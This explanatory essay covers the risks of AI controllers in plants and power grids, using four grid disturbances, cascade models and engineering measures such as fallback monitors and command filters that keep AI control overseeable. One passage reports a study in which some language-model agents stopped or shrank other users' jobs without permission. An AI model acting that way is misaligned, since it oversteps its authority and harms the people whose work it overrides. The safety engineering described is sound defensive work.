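Bianchi and colleagues point out that if a model and a person have the same error rate, the faster one makes more errors in a given time. ENEOS's operators used to adjust the two valves about every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. If one adjustment in 10,000 were harmful, the operators would make a harmful one about every 104 days, while a controller that acted once a minute would make one about every seven days. This comparison somewhat overstates the controller's risk, because frequent adjustments can be smaller and each can correct the one before.

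The number of actions that follow one another before a person sees any of them also matters. CISA does not explain how AI would cause cascading failures through tighter coupling of actions, but one possibility is that a direct connection removes a pause in which an operator could catch a mistake, such as the time between reading a forecast and entering a new target. Bianchi and colleagues suggest restoring the pause, for example by adding a confirmation screen to a car that takes instructions through a language model, which would reduce the coupling.

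A slow controller can also be dangerous. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet a plant's timing requirements and that a cloud connection can delay data. A late correction can make the tank's level swing, just as a late sensor reading does.

### Many sites with one model

Bianchi and colleagues add a third property, availability, to Perrow's complexity and tight coupling. A model is easier to obtain than a nuclear reactor because anyone can copy it, so the same weakness can exist in many places at once. *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024) lists dependency on a supplier among the risks of AI in electricity systems. If many sites rely on one supplier's model or data feed, they can all go wrong at the same time.

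Suppose 1,000 buildings have AI controllers, and each controller has a 1% chance of wrongly switching on 100 kilowatts of heating on any evening. If the errors are independent, about ten buildings do this each evening, adding 1 megawatt to demand, and the number almost never exceeds 25. If all 1,000 rely on the same faulty price forecast, they all switch on together one evening in 100, adding 100 megawatts, and none do on the other 99. The average error is the same in both cases, and an owner who tests one building would see no difference, but a grid operator would see it in total demand.

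Models can also be linked in a chain, where one model's error becomes the next one's input. In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues classified AI as complex but loosely coupled because few products connected models in this way. They expected such connections to become more common, and in industry this has begun. The Fadhili gas plant, for example, uses several coordinated agents as controllers. Coordination may prevent the agents from working against one another, but it also means an error in one can spread to the others.

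### Where learning restores slack

The same technology can give operators more time. If a forecast at two o'clock shows that the wind will drop at four, operators can start a power station that needs an hour to warm up, which they couldn't do in time if they found out at ten to four. In the simulation with more variable demand, correcting the estimates cut the error in demand by about 26%, from 6.5 to 4.8 megawatts, and the share of time with warnings by about 17%. The controller also failed early less often. An accurate early warning of equipment trouble also gives operators more time, but CISA notes that false alarms distract them and can cause further mistakes.

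Van Soest and colleagues used a computer model to test several AI applications in whole power systems. Applications on the customer's side of the meter, such as shifting electricity use to other hours, improved energy security. They found no evidence that applications on the utility's side did the same, though they say this may be due to their method. Combining applications did not necessarily improve every result, so a planner cannot simply add up their separate benefits.

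In a working plant, ENEOS's controller freed operators from adjusting two valves four times an hour. According to Control Global's sponsored account, it has run for more than four years without problems related to the model. It also kept working through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C. Operators who make fewer routine adjustments have more attention for unusual events, but they may also get out of practice.

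Whether a learned controller helps can depend on the task, even within one column. Rosenthal compared the language model with model predictive control, a standard industrial method that plans ahead using equations for the plant. When the column had to reach its targets from far outside its normal state, the language model's accumulated error, measured near the worst end of the runs, was 59, compared with 162 for model predictive control. When the column was already on target and had to withstand a disturbance, the language model scored 3.9, about ten times worse than model predictive control's 0.38. The advantage on the first task may also be specific to one model, since a second language model finished only 33 of 800 runs of that task.

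A learned controller does not necessarily need more information to do better. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) studied controllers that reroute power through a grid. They concluded that reinforcement learning was effective only when combined with a few expert rules, a two-valued reward, and observations restricted to how heavily each line was loaded.

### Scoring a controller

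Williams and Yampolskiy offer a way to rate these effects before an accident. They start with four indicators of whether people could intervene in time:

- Time delay is roughly how long the AI's output takes to have a significant effect, such as seconds, minutes or hours.
- Observability runs from 0 for a complete black box to 5 for a system whose relevant workings anyone can easily understand.
- Human attention is how many hours a day an operator spends monitoring the AI when nothing seems wrong, or how long passes between checks.
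- Correctability runs from 0, if nobody can correct a failure, to 5, if correction is trivial. It is high when staff can switch the AI off without disruption or a backup can quickly take over.

They then combine coupling with the complexity of interactions to grade the risk of a system accident:

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
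| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The ratings lead to recommendations. For instance, an AI that staff can neither correct easily nor take offline should have a backup that does not use AI. At medium risk or above, designers should look for ways to reduce complexity around the AI.

Williams and Yampolskiy also claim that broadening an AI component's role makes a system harder to comprehend and so increases normal accidents. They argue this from Perrow's theory and do not measure the effect. Testing it would require comparing accident rates at similar plants, some with broad AI controllers and some with narrow ones.

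The scheme depends on judgement. The paper that proposes it applies it to a robot vacuum cleaner, a Twitter chatbot and the fictional computer HAL 9000, but not to an industrial plant. It estimates the most damage the vacuum cleaner could do at a few hundred dollars, but a footnote describes how a similar robot became tangled in a sleeping person's hair and paramedics had to remove it.

### A distillation column scored twice

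A distillation column like Rosenthal's can be used to compare wide and narrow controllers. The column separates two liquids by boiling them. Steam heats the bottom, and a reflux valve returns some of the condensed liquid to the top. Suppose a wide AI controller reads every instrument, optimizes for both purity and energy savings, and moves both the steam and reflux valves. The narrow version may only change one temperature setpoint near the top of the column, within a range of 78 to 82°C, and conventional control loops do the rest. Both versions act without approval and in all conditions, so they differ only in their task and available actions.

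The scores below are illustrative, and another engineer might reasonably move any of them by a point.

| | Wide scope | One setpoint in a band | What mainly determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time delay | Minutes | Minutes | The plant |
| Observability | 2 | 3 | The model and its scope |
| Human attention | 1 hour a day | 1 hour a day | Staffing |
| Correctability | 3 | 4 | Scope and the backup |
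| Coupling | High | High or medium | The plant's slack and the AI's connections |
| Interactions | Complex | Moderate | The plant and the AI's scope |
| Risk of a system accident | Catastrophic | High or medium | The two rows above |

Observability improves because an operator can compare one number with two limits, but it rises by only one point because the model that chooses the number may be as opaque as before. Correctability improves because, if the AI stops, the temperature setpoint can stay at its last value while the conventional loops continue. With the wide scope, a person or another system must take over two valves at once.

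The time delay does not change, because liquid and vapour move through the column at the same speed however the setpoint was chosen. Human attention also stays the same unless managers change the staffing, though it could fall if a quieter controller gives operators less reason to check the process.

Narrowing the AI's scope prevents it from combining both valves in unexpected ways, but does not remove the interactions that belong to the column itself. In Rosenthal's column, adjusting the reflux alone changes the top purity about 36 times as much as it does when another controller is holding the bottom purity constant. Engineers call this coupling, but in Perrow's terms it is an interaction.

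The coupling score depends on how coupling is defined. Williams and Yampolskiy measure the number and strength of the AI's connections to other components. By that measure, narrowing the controller's scope reduces coupling from high to medium, and the risk falls to medium. Perrow's definition is about slack, and the column holds no more liquid than before, so coupling stays high and the risk falls by only one grade, from catastrophic to high. The permitted temperature band can still protect slack if engineers place its edges well inside the safety limits. If 82°C is itself the safety limit, the controller can use up the whole margin without leaving its permitted range.

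Narrowing a controller's scope can also reduce its benefits. ENEOS's staff said that a person could not operate both valves at once but the AI could, so a version with one setpoint might lose some of the energy savings and stability that justified installing it. The owner might then add a second narrow controller for the bottom of the column. Each controller would score well alone, but the scores would omit the interaction between the two ends of the column unless the assessor rated both controllers as one system.

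## How controllers with small tasks together cause large failures

Power grids depend on many thousands of controllers with very small tasks, such as protection relays, which can only open a breaker. Four disturbances between 2003 and 2025 show that such controllers can still cause large failures together. These controllers were conventional, not learned from data, so the events are good evidence about narrow scope but only indirect evidence about AI.

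Most of the devices did what they were set to do. Some had settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid, and a few malfunctioned. Testing devices one at a time can catch malfunctions, but a setting that is harmless in one device may be dangerous when thousands share it.

### Relays in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the interrupted demand as 61,800 MW, which is roughly the output of sixty large power stations.

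It began at 13:31, when a 597 MW generating unit near Cleveland shut down. From about 14:14 the control room of FirstEnergy, the local utility, had no working alarms, and nobody there realised for more than an hour. From 15:05, main lines near Cleveland and Akron touched untrimmed trees. Relays correctly disconnected the lines, since contact with a tree causes a short circuit, but the power then moved to the remaining lines.

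At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected another main line, Sammis-Star, although it had no short circuit. Relays of this type divide the voltage on a line by the current to get its apparent impedance:

Z = V / I

The relay trips if Z, the voltage divided by the current, stays below a limit for a set time. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so Z falls. For example, a healthy line might carry 1 kiloampere at 200 kilovolts, which gives 200 ohms. A short circuit on a distant line might change these to 2.5 kiloamperes and 150 kilovolts, which gives 60 ohms. But a heavy overload while the voltage is already low might produce 3 kiloamperes at 180 kilovolts, which is also 60 ohms. The relay cannot distinguish the two, so it disconnects the line in both cases.

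The Sammis-Star line tripped on a backup relay setting called zone 3. This setting covers faults well beyond the end of the line, in case the relays closer to them fail, and trips the line after only a second or two. Over the next five minutes, another 13 important lines tripped on zone 3 or similar settings. The Task Force found that all the relays that tripped these lines "operated according to their settings".

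Those relay settings tightened the grid's coupling, in Perrow's terms, by leaving operators no time to act. An overloaded line heats up and sags slowly. One in Ohio carried 160 to 180% of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it tripped. The Task Force estimated that without the zone 3 trips, each line might have lasted up to 20 or 30 minutes. If the decline had taken between 15 minutes and an hour, operators might have had time to deliberately disconnect some customers and keep the power on for the rest.

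After more lines tripped at 16:10:38, power for Detroit and Cleveland looped around Lake Erie through New York and Ontario, in a surge that peaked at 3,700 MW. Power stations then began to disconnect to protect their equipment, and by 16:13 the grid had lost more than 508 generating units. In such shortages, grids automatically disconnect blocks of customers as the frequency falls, but many generators were set to go offline before this could balance supply and demand. Some were set to trip at 90% of normal voltage or higher, although a motor does not stall until about 70%. Nobody knows exactly how many units tripped correctly, because investigators got no useful information about why 40% of the lost units went offline.

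Disconnection also limited the blackout. Long lines between Pennsylvania and New York tripped early, which helped protect the grid to the south and west. Most of New England separated with nearly enough generation for its own demand and kept its power. A general rule against disconnecting could therefore have made the blackout larger.

### Solar inverters in the Blue Cut fire

A solar plant feeds the grid through inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into alternating current and stop when voltage or frequency leaves a set range. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused 15 short circuits on high-voltage lines, and relays cleared all of them normally. One of them, at 11:45, lasted about 42 milliseconds and caused the grid to lose 1,178 MW of solar power.

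The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's grids. According to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), the short circuit did not cut off any solar plant. The inverters stopped in response to it, for three different reasons (the figures are approximate and add up to slightly more than the total):

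- About 700 MW tripped on a false frequency reading. The short circuit distorted the voltage wave, and the inverters calculated a frequency below 57 hertz when the true frequency never fell below 59.867. Their settings made them trip within 10 milliseconds, which is less than one full cycle of the wave they were measuring.
- About 450 MW paused as configured because the voltage had dropped below 90% of normal. These inverters returned to full output over about two minutes.
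- About 100 MW tripped on the inverters' own protection against excess current. The manufacturers had not found out why.

Only the last group clearly malfunctioned. The first group had a bad measurement and a setting based on a misunderstanding. NERC's standard listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 hertz or lower. Manufacturers thought this required a generator to disconnect, but it only permitted it to. Many manufacturers also took their default settings from a standard for small generators on local networks, where quick disconnection was desirable because it stopped a generator from energising a section that had separated from the main grid. The same behaviour was hazardous in large solar plants on the main grid.

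The main fix was to make the inverters wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency. NERC also reports that the local utility and grid operator found 11 such losses of solar power between August 2016 and May 2017, a pattern nobody had noticed before the fire. Simulations showed that one short circuit could lower the voltage below 90% at inverters supplying about 7,200 MW.

NERC and WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four similar losses in 2024. In the largest, the grid lost 1,046 MW of solar and wind power after a single fault, which the protection system again cleared normally.

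### Data centres in Virginia

On 10 July 2024, the grid lost demand instead of generation. At 19:00:23, a lightning arrester, a device that diverts surges to the ground, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. The line's automatic controls disconnected it and then tried to reconnect it, because most short circuits clear by themselves within moments. This one was permanent, and the controls made three attempts from each end of the line, so the area had six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42–66 milliseconds and reduced the voltage nearby to 25–40% of normal.

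Data centres switch to batteries or generators when the voltage dips. Many also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, stay on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes an incident in which the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours, out of a total loss of about 1,500 MW.

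Apart from the arrester, the equipment seems to have worked as intended. The relays cleared each fault, the reconnection scheme tried to reconnect the line, and the data centres protected their computers. NERC attributes most of the loss to how the reconnection scheme interacted with the counting rule. If the controls had waited a little over a minute before the second round of attempts, no minute would have contained three dips. But the engineers who programmed those controls had no obvious reason to know how the data centres counted dips.

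Each site was small compared with the total loss. In *Data Center Event*, Bauer (2025) counts about 60 points of demand that lost between 2 and 85 MW each. The combined loss exceeded the output of a large power station. Grid planners had traditionally prepared for losing that much generation, but not that much demand. With less power flowing, the local voltage rose to 107% of normal, and operators had to disconnect equipment that was supporting the voltage.

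No blackout followed, but the potential loss has grown. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW moved to backup power after a fault on one line in the same area, the largest such transfer on record for PJM, the region's grid operator. In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton (2026) attributes the transfer to the data centres' likely response to low voltage. PJM rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes, and the standards allow 30. A PJM staff member said the fault had cleared normally and the data centres were disconnecting too early.

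### Overvoltage in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power because the voltage was too high. Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long, lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, so the voltage tends to rise when less power flows through them.

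ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European transmission operators, describes a grid with little margin that day. Its voltage had varied noticeably since 10:30. The Spanish and French operators had used agreed methods to damp oscillations in the power flow. These methods reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage, though it stayed within limits. Spanish operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, while the oscillations were lowering the voltage. Staff had to switch these reactors by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

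| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

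These generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage and pushed other generators towards their own limits. Emergency schemes then automatically disconnected customers, but this could not stop the overvoltage. Disconnecting demand tends to raise the voltage further because it reduces the load on the lines. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW.

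Some of the equipment operated within the rules. Spain's 400-kilovolt network could at times run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. Meyer-Tien explains in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts, so the margin was at most 5 kilovolts. Many wind and solar plants kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. When such a plant's output dropped, it absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose.

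ENTSO-E also found that some conventional generators did not absorb or supply reactive power as closely as Spain's rules required, and that many protection settings either departed from the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. It assigns no liability and says some generators may have been exempt. Investigators also struggled to establish what individual devices had done, and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that they were still missing data from Spanish companies in October 2025.

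### Protecting one device at the grid's expense

In all four events, disconnecting made sense for the device or its owner but moved the problem elsewhere.

| Event | What disconnecting protected | Effect on the rest of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | A line, from a suspected short circuit | Other lines carried more current |
| 2016 | An inverter, from abnormal voltage or frequency | The grid had less generation, so frequency fell |
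| 2024 | Computers and their cooling, from repeated dips | The grid had less demand, so voltage and frequency rose |
| 2025 | A generator, from high voltage | The grid absorbed less reactive power, so voltage rose further |

The 2003 and 2025 events were cascades, in which each disconnection made the next more likely. Suppose five parallel lines supply an area, each carrying 80 MW, and each line has a relay that disconnects it above 95 MW. If one line fails, the other four must carry 100 MW each, so their relays disconnect them too. The area loses all its supply even though each relay protected its own line from overload.

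In 2016 and 2024, many devices responded to the same signal at once. The data centres disconnected because the voltage was low. Their disconnection raised the voltage, so it did not trigger other sites to disconnect. The danger came from many devices following the same rules. If the 60 sites had each counted voltage dips differently, fewer would have disconnected at the third dip.

The 2003 and 2025 blackouts fit Perrow's definition of a system accident. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the 2025 blackout to many interacting factors and calls it the first event of its kind. The other two events were near misses, but they are hard to reconcile with Perrow's classification of power grids as linear. Nobody had planned the link between a line's reconnection scheme and its customers' counting rules, and the people on either side could not see it, which fits his definition of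 a complex interaction.

### How far a cascade spreads

A simple model describes how cascades grow. Suppose each failure directly causes r more on average. One initial failure then causes r others, those cause r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The expected total is 2 failures if r is 0.5, 10 if r is 0.9, and 100 if r is 0.99. The formula does not apply when r is 1 or more, because a cascade may then keep growing until there is no equipment left to fail.

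Cascades vary widely in size, even when r is the same. Suppose the number of failures that each failure causes varies randomly around an average of r (following a Poisson distribution, the usual choice). About 61% of cascades then stop at the first failure when r is 0.5, and 41% do when r is 0.9. But about one in 60 exceeds 100 failures when r is 0.9, while practically none do when r is 0.5. A grid with a dangerously high r can therefore have a long record of mostly minor incidents.

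The model also helps show what a narrower controller would have to achieve. If r is 0.9, 20 initial failures a year on the grid lead to about 200 failures in all. Halving the initial failures cuts the total to about 100. Lowering r to 0.8 has the same effect on the total and also makes the largest cascades much rarer. Restricting a controller so that it makes fewer mistakes reduces initial failures, but it doesn't change r if the controller still disconnects as soon as its neighbours are in trouble. A very cautious disconnection rule could raise r.

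In real cascades, r changes over time. In 2003 the main lines failed one by one for an hour, and then thousands of events followed within three minutes. In Spain the losses grew from 355 to 727 to 928 MW, as one would expect with r above 1, though three steps are too few for a good estimate. The model describes failures that spread from one device to another, so it doesn't fit the Virginia event, in which the data centres reacted to a common cause.

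### What carries over to AI controllers

This mechanism does not require fixed rules. An AI controller trained to protect one generator would learn to disconnect early if doing so kept the generator safe and its training did not penalize effects elsewhere. Its simulator might also treat the grid's voltage as unaffected by what controllers do. The controller would then never encounter the effect of thousands of others acting the same way, and tests in that simulator would not reveal the problem. Driverless cars could have a similar problem if a fleet stops together and blocks the road, even though each car may be right to stop when in doubt.

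Copies of one model are particularly likely to act alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine language-model agents could complete up to eight jobs if the agents spread their requests well. Groups using a model called Sol completed an average of 5.12 jobs when all nine agents received the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each agent received a different number. The overall share of requests for one option hardly changed, but the agents spread their requests much better. With another model, Haiku, the numbers made no difference because the agents chose the same option every time.

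This result suggests that deliberately giving devices on a grid different delays or thresholds would be a cheap precaution. If the data centres' limits had ranged from two to six dips, their demand would have dropped in several smaller steps. This would help less in a cascade like Spain's, where the first disconnections pushed the remaining generators towards their limits.

A learned controller would be harder to repair after such an event. Engineers could read the inverters' 57-hertz limit and 10-millisecond delay, see the mistake and change a number. A neural network has no single setting like that, so they would have to find the fault by testing and correct it by retraining, which might also change other responses. But a learned relay could use more measurements than one voltage and one current, so it might distinguish an overload from a distant short circuit. The four events provide no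 evidence for or against either possibility.

### Whether a wider view would help

If narrow controllers fail because each lacks information about the others, one remedy is a controller that covers the whole grid. To manage voltage, it would read measurements from many substations and decide how much reactive power each generator, reactor and solar plant should absorb. In an emergency, it would decide which customers to disconnect or where to split the grid.

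At 12:32 on the day of the Spanish blackout, the grid still had about 42% of its shunt reactor capacity in reserve, but people had to switch it on. A coordinated automatic system might have connected some of it before the generators reached their limits. According to the Task Force, disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star tripped might have prevented the whole 2003 blackout. FirstEnergy's operators did not know they needed to do this, partly because their alarms had failed.

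However, shedding the 1,500 MW did not require a wide-area controller. The Task Force had in mind under-voltage load shedding, in which devices disconnect preselected customers when the local voltage drops. Each device's task is as narrow as a relay's, but engineers choose its limit after studying the whole area. Most of the other remedies also leave the controller's scope unchanged and rely on people to consider the wider system when they choose the settings. The inverters wait five seconds, generators' limits should let load shedding act first, and NERC advises grid operators to consider voltage-sensitive customers when they set reconnection schemes.

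Perrow's theory also gives a reason to be wary of central controllers, although he thought that tightly coupled systems need central control. A controller that sends commands to every generator connects equipment that used to be separate, so a mistake in one place can affect all of it at once. The controller may also act too quickly for anyone to intervene, which tightens the coupling further.

On the day of the 2003 blackout, the Midwest's regional coordinator, MISO, was using a program called a state estimator, which combines measurements into a picture of the whole network. At about 12:15 its results became unreliable because nobody had yet set up an automatic link for the status of one line. An analyst corrected the fault but forgot to turn the program's automatic schedule back on, and went to lunch. When staff restarted it at about 14:40, it failed again because it lacked the status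 of a line in southern Ohio that had tripped at 14:02. It did not return to normal until 16:04, two minutes before the Sammis-Star line tripped.

According to the Task Force, the line in southern Ohio had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's network. It contributed to the blackout only because the missing information disabled the estimator. The estimator was meant to let operators see a large area, but it also linked two otherwise unrelated parts of that area. MISO considered the software unfinished and has since completed it. In this case the estimator only informed people, but an automatic controller that relied on the same estimates could have acted on a wrong picture of the grid.

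Emergency schemes that cover a large area are also hard to trigger at the right time. Investigators simulated whether such a scheme could have detected the 2003 cascade and split the grid at chosen boundaries. They concluded that it would not have worked, because nothing that happened that day could have triggered it in time, and the split itself might have caused swings as damaging as those it was meant to stop. One existing scheme, meant to respond to the loss of the line between New England and Canada's Maritime provinces, did act that day. The power surge triggered it even though the line stayed in service, and it cut 380 MW of generation.

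### Separate agents compared with one shared agent

The best direct comparison between separate AI agents and one central agent comes from office tasks. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested up to five language models in 77 scenarios where several people wanted something from a limited shared resource. In one arrangement, a single agent served everyone. In the others, each person had a separate agent, which either could or could not message the other agents.

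The largest gap appeared when 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table shows the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible result for two Anthropic models.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One shared agent | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents with messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents without messages | 7% | 2% |

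With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Some agents built on other companies' models instead interfered with one another, stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so interference that wronged individual users often helped the group.

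Communication did not reliably solve the problem. In simulated clinics where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar, Opus 5 teams that could send messages succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 81.0% for teams that relied on shared patient notes. In group bookings, agents often committed to an order before reading messages they had already been sent. When the platform blocked the final order until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they were rerun without this change.

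Better rules let separate agents outperform a single shared agent in several tests. When the researchers told the clinic agents not to turn urgent patients away, to use information from other callers and to book before ending a call, their success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. The shared agent reached 84.3% with Opus 5 and 74.2% with Sonnet 5, but it didn't have these instructions, so the comparison favours the teams. In the computing budget test, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value also let teams of four and eight outperform the single agent, but not the largest teams.

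These results support central coordination only when the separate agents have no good common rules. Paliskara and colleagues also gave the central agent every user's request directly, an advantage it would not have on a grid. In 2003, for example, MISO's coordinators had to reconstruct the state of their network from incomplete data. The experiments also had no physical process that could get out of control while the agents talked.

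The difference in speed affects which remedies could transfer to a grid. An agent that sets power stations' targets has time to read its neighbours' messages before it acts, but a relay does not. People therefore have to coordinate a relay with its neighbours when they choose its settings.

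## How a controller's scope is restricted in practice

Careful settings are often enough for a relay, because an engineer can read every rule it follows. An AI controller also needs limits that hold when its model has errors nobody has found. Engineers have six main ways to set these limits, all of which rest on assumptions that can fail. They can restrict the AI to giving advice, limit how far and how fast it moves equipment, specify the conditions in which it may run, keep a fallback controller ready, filter its commands, or add a trip system the AI cannot change.

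### Advice without authority

Having an operator make every decision firmly limits the AI only if its computer has no connection through which it could send a command. CISA therefore prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system and the AI system has no standing access to the plant's network.

CISA's example is a model that predicts when equipment will need maintenance and can read plant data but not change anything. A separate statistical check looks for unusual predictions, and the plant logs the model's inputs and outputs. If the model wrongly predicts that a healthy generator will fail, the owner may replace parts too early, but the generator keeps running. A missed fault is more serious, especially if the owner has cut back on inspections because the model seemed reliable.

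Limiting an AI controller to giving advice depends on operators having the time and information to reject bad advice. Suppose a controller would normally adjust a valve once a minute. If it only recommended each adjustment, it would produce 480 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and an operator who spent 30 seconds on each would need four hours. Most operators would soon approve them without checking them. Advice is therefore better suited to slow decisions, such as setting maintenance dates or the next day's output.

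CISA recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or what they can see and hear. This works when the AI predicts that a pump is about to fail, but it is less useful for a recommendation about next week's electricity demand, which nobody can observe yet.

### Limits on size and speed

Engineers can also let the AI act but put a small program between it and the equipment. The program replaces any command outside a permitted range with the nearest permitted value. It then shortens any step that is too large, so that

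|u(now) − u(before)| ≤ r

where u is how far the valve is open and r is the largest change allowed in one step.

Suppose a water tank's inlet valve must stay between 30% and 60% open and can move by at most two percentage points a minute. The valve is 40% open when the AI controller commands it to open to 90%. The valve takes ten minutes to reach 60% and stops there, so an operator has ten minutes to notice. Without the limits, it would open to 90% as fast as its motor allowed.

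This program is only a few lines long, so engineers can test it thoroughly without knowing anything about the AI model. But they have to assume that the whole range is safe and that slow movement is safer than fast movement. The second assumption is wrong when the tank is about to overflow. At two percentage points a minute, the valve needs 15 minutes to go from 60% to 30%, and a tank gaining 10 litres per second can overflow in ten minutes. One solution is to let the valve close quickly but open slowly. A power station has no equivalent safe direction, because the grid can have too much generation as well as too little.

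A speed limit also does not stop a long series of small mistakes, so an AI controller that is wrong for 15 minutes can still move the valve across its entire range. Each limit applies to only one device, so the limits would not stop 1,000 buildings from switching on their heating together.

### A stated operating domain

To define an operating domain, engineers list the conditions in which they have tested the controller and choose a measurement for each. A distillation column's list might require:

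- a flow into the column between 80% and 110% of normal
- an outdoor temperature between −5 and 35°C
- instruments that all pass their self-checks
- no start-up or maintenance in progress

A program checks the list of conditions before every action. If any condition fails, the AI controller stops and a conventional controller or an operator takes over. CISA advises owners to set such thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, including thresholds for the quality of the AI's output.

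The list stops the controller from working in conditions the engineers knew they had not tested, but it doesn't help with conditions they did not think to measure. A new supplier's raw material, for example, could change how the column behaves while every listed measurement stays in range.

Checking each reading against its own range can also permit untested combinations. If high flows occurred only in summer during testing, a high flow on a freezing day passes both checks, although the model has never processed that combination. Engineers can instead calculate how far the current readings are from the nearest readings in the training data, and stop the controller when the distance exceeds a limit, which they have to choose.

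A sensitive check can produce many false alarms, and CISA tells owners to compare their number with how often the real problem occurs. If conditions are unfamiliar for one hour in 1,000, a detector that catches 99% of those hours and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about ten ordinary hours for every unfamiliar one. Staff may loosen the check after seeing that ten out of eleven interruptions were unnecessary. Each interruption is also a handover, which can itself go wrong.

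Control could also pass back and forth every few seconds if the flow hovers around 110%, the edge of the domain. Engineers can prevent this by requiring the flow to stay below, say, 105% for ten minutes before the AI controller may resume.

### A monitor that switches to a fallback controller

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed a design called Simplex in the 1990s, originally so that engineers could upgrade control software while a system was running. It combines an advanced controller, which can be an AI, with a simpler, well-tested fallback controller. A monitor switches control of the equipment between them. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, whose flight controls had a backup based on those of the older 747.

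The monitor does not have to judge whether the AI's commands are sensible. It only has to calculate whether the fallback controller could still keep the process safe if it took over at the next check. For the water tank, which overflows at 3 metres, an engineer could work out the switching level as follows:

1. In the worst fault, the tank gains 10 litres per second, so the level rises by 10 centimetres a minute.
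2. The monitor checks the level once a minute, so it may notice a problem up to 10 centimetres late.
3. The valve takes two minutes to close, during which the level rises by at most another 20 centimetres.
4. The monitor must therefore switch when the level reaches 2.7 metres.

If the engineer chose 2.9 metres instead, the tank could overflow even though the monitor and the fallback controller both worked as designed.

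The method depends on slack. In a tank with a tenth of the floor area, the level would rise by a metre a minute. It would rise 3 metres during the same delays, so the monitor would have to switch while the tank was empty. For a fallback controller to work here, the owner would need a faster valve, more frequent checks or a larger tank.

With Simplex, engineers have to prove that the fallback controller can recover from every state in which the monitor would leave the AI in charge. This is much easier to prove for a controller that follows a formula than for an AI model. The proof doesn't depend on the AI model, so it still holds after the supplier retrains the model.

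However, the proof holds only if the sensors and valves work, and the fallback controller usually shares them with the AI. It also assumes that the plant has not changed since the engineers did the calculation. If the owner later installs a larger inlet pipe, the level may rise faster than 10 centimetres a minute, and acting at 2.7 metres would then be too late.

CISA's guidance is less strict than Simplex. It recommends that any process using AI have a way back to conventional automation or manual control, but doesn't specify a monitor or a proof. It warns that adding AI inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail, and advises owners to include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their safety procedures. It also recommends that contracts with suppliers specify when AI features can be turned off, and that the operator control this.

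### A filter that alters unsafe commands

A monitor takes the AI controller out of action altogether. A filter leaves it running and changes only the commands that would bring the process too close to a limit too quickly. Many filters use what control engineers call a control barrier function, h, which measures the distance to the limit. It is positive on the safe side and zero at the limit. The filter enforces the rule

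h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the remaining distance the process may use up in one step.

Suppose a gas vessel has a limit of 10 bar and the pressure is now 8 bar, so h is 2. If γ is 0.25, h must be at least 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 at the next step, so the pressure can be at most 8.5 bar. If the pressure rises by the maximum each time, the next two limits are 8.875 and about 9.16 bar. The permitted increases keep shrinking, so the pressure can approach 10 bar but never pass it. If γ were 1, the pressure could go straight to 10 bar, and if γ were 0, it could not rise at all.

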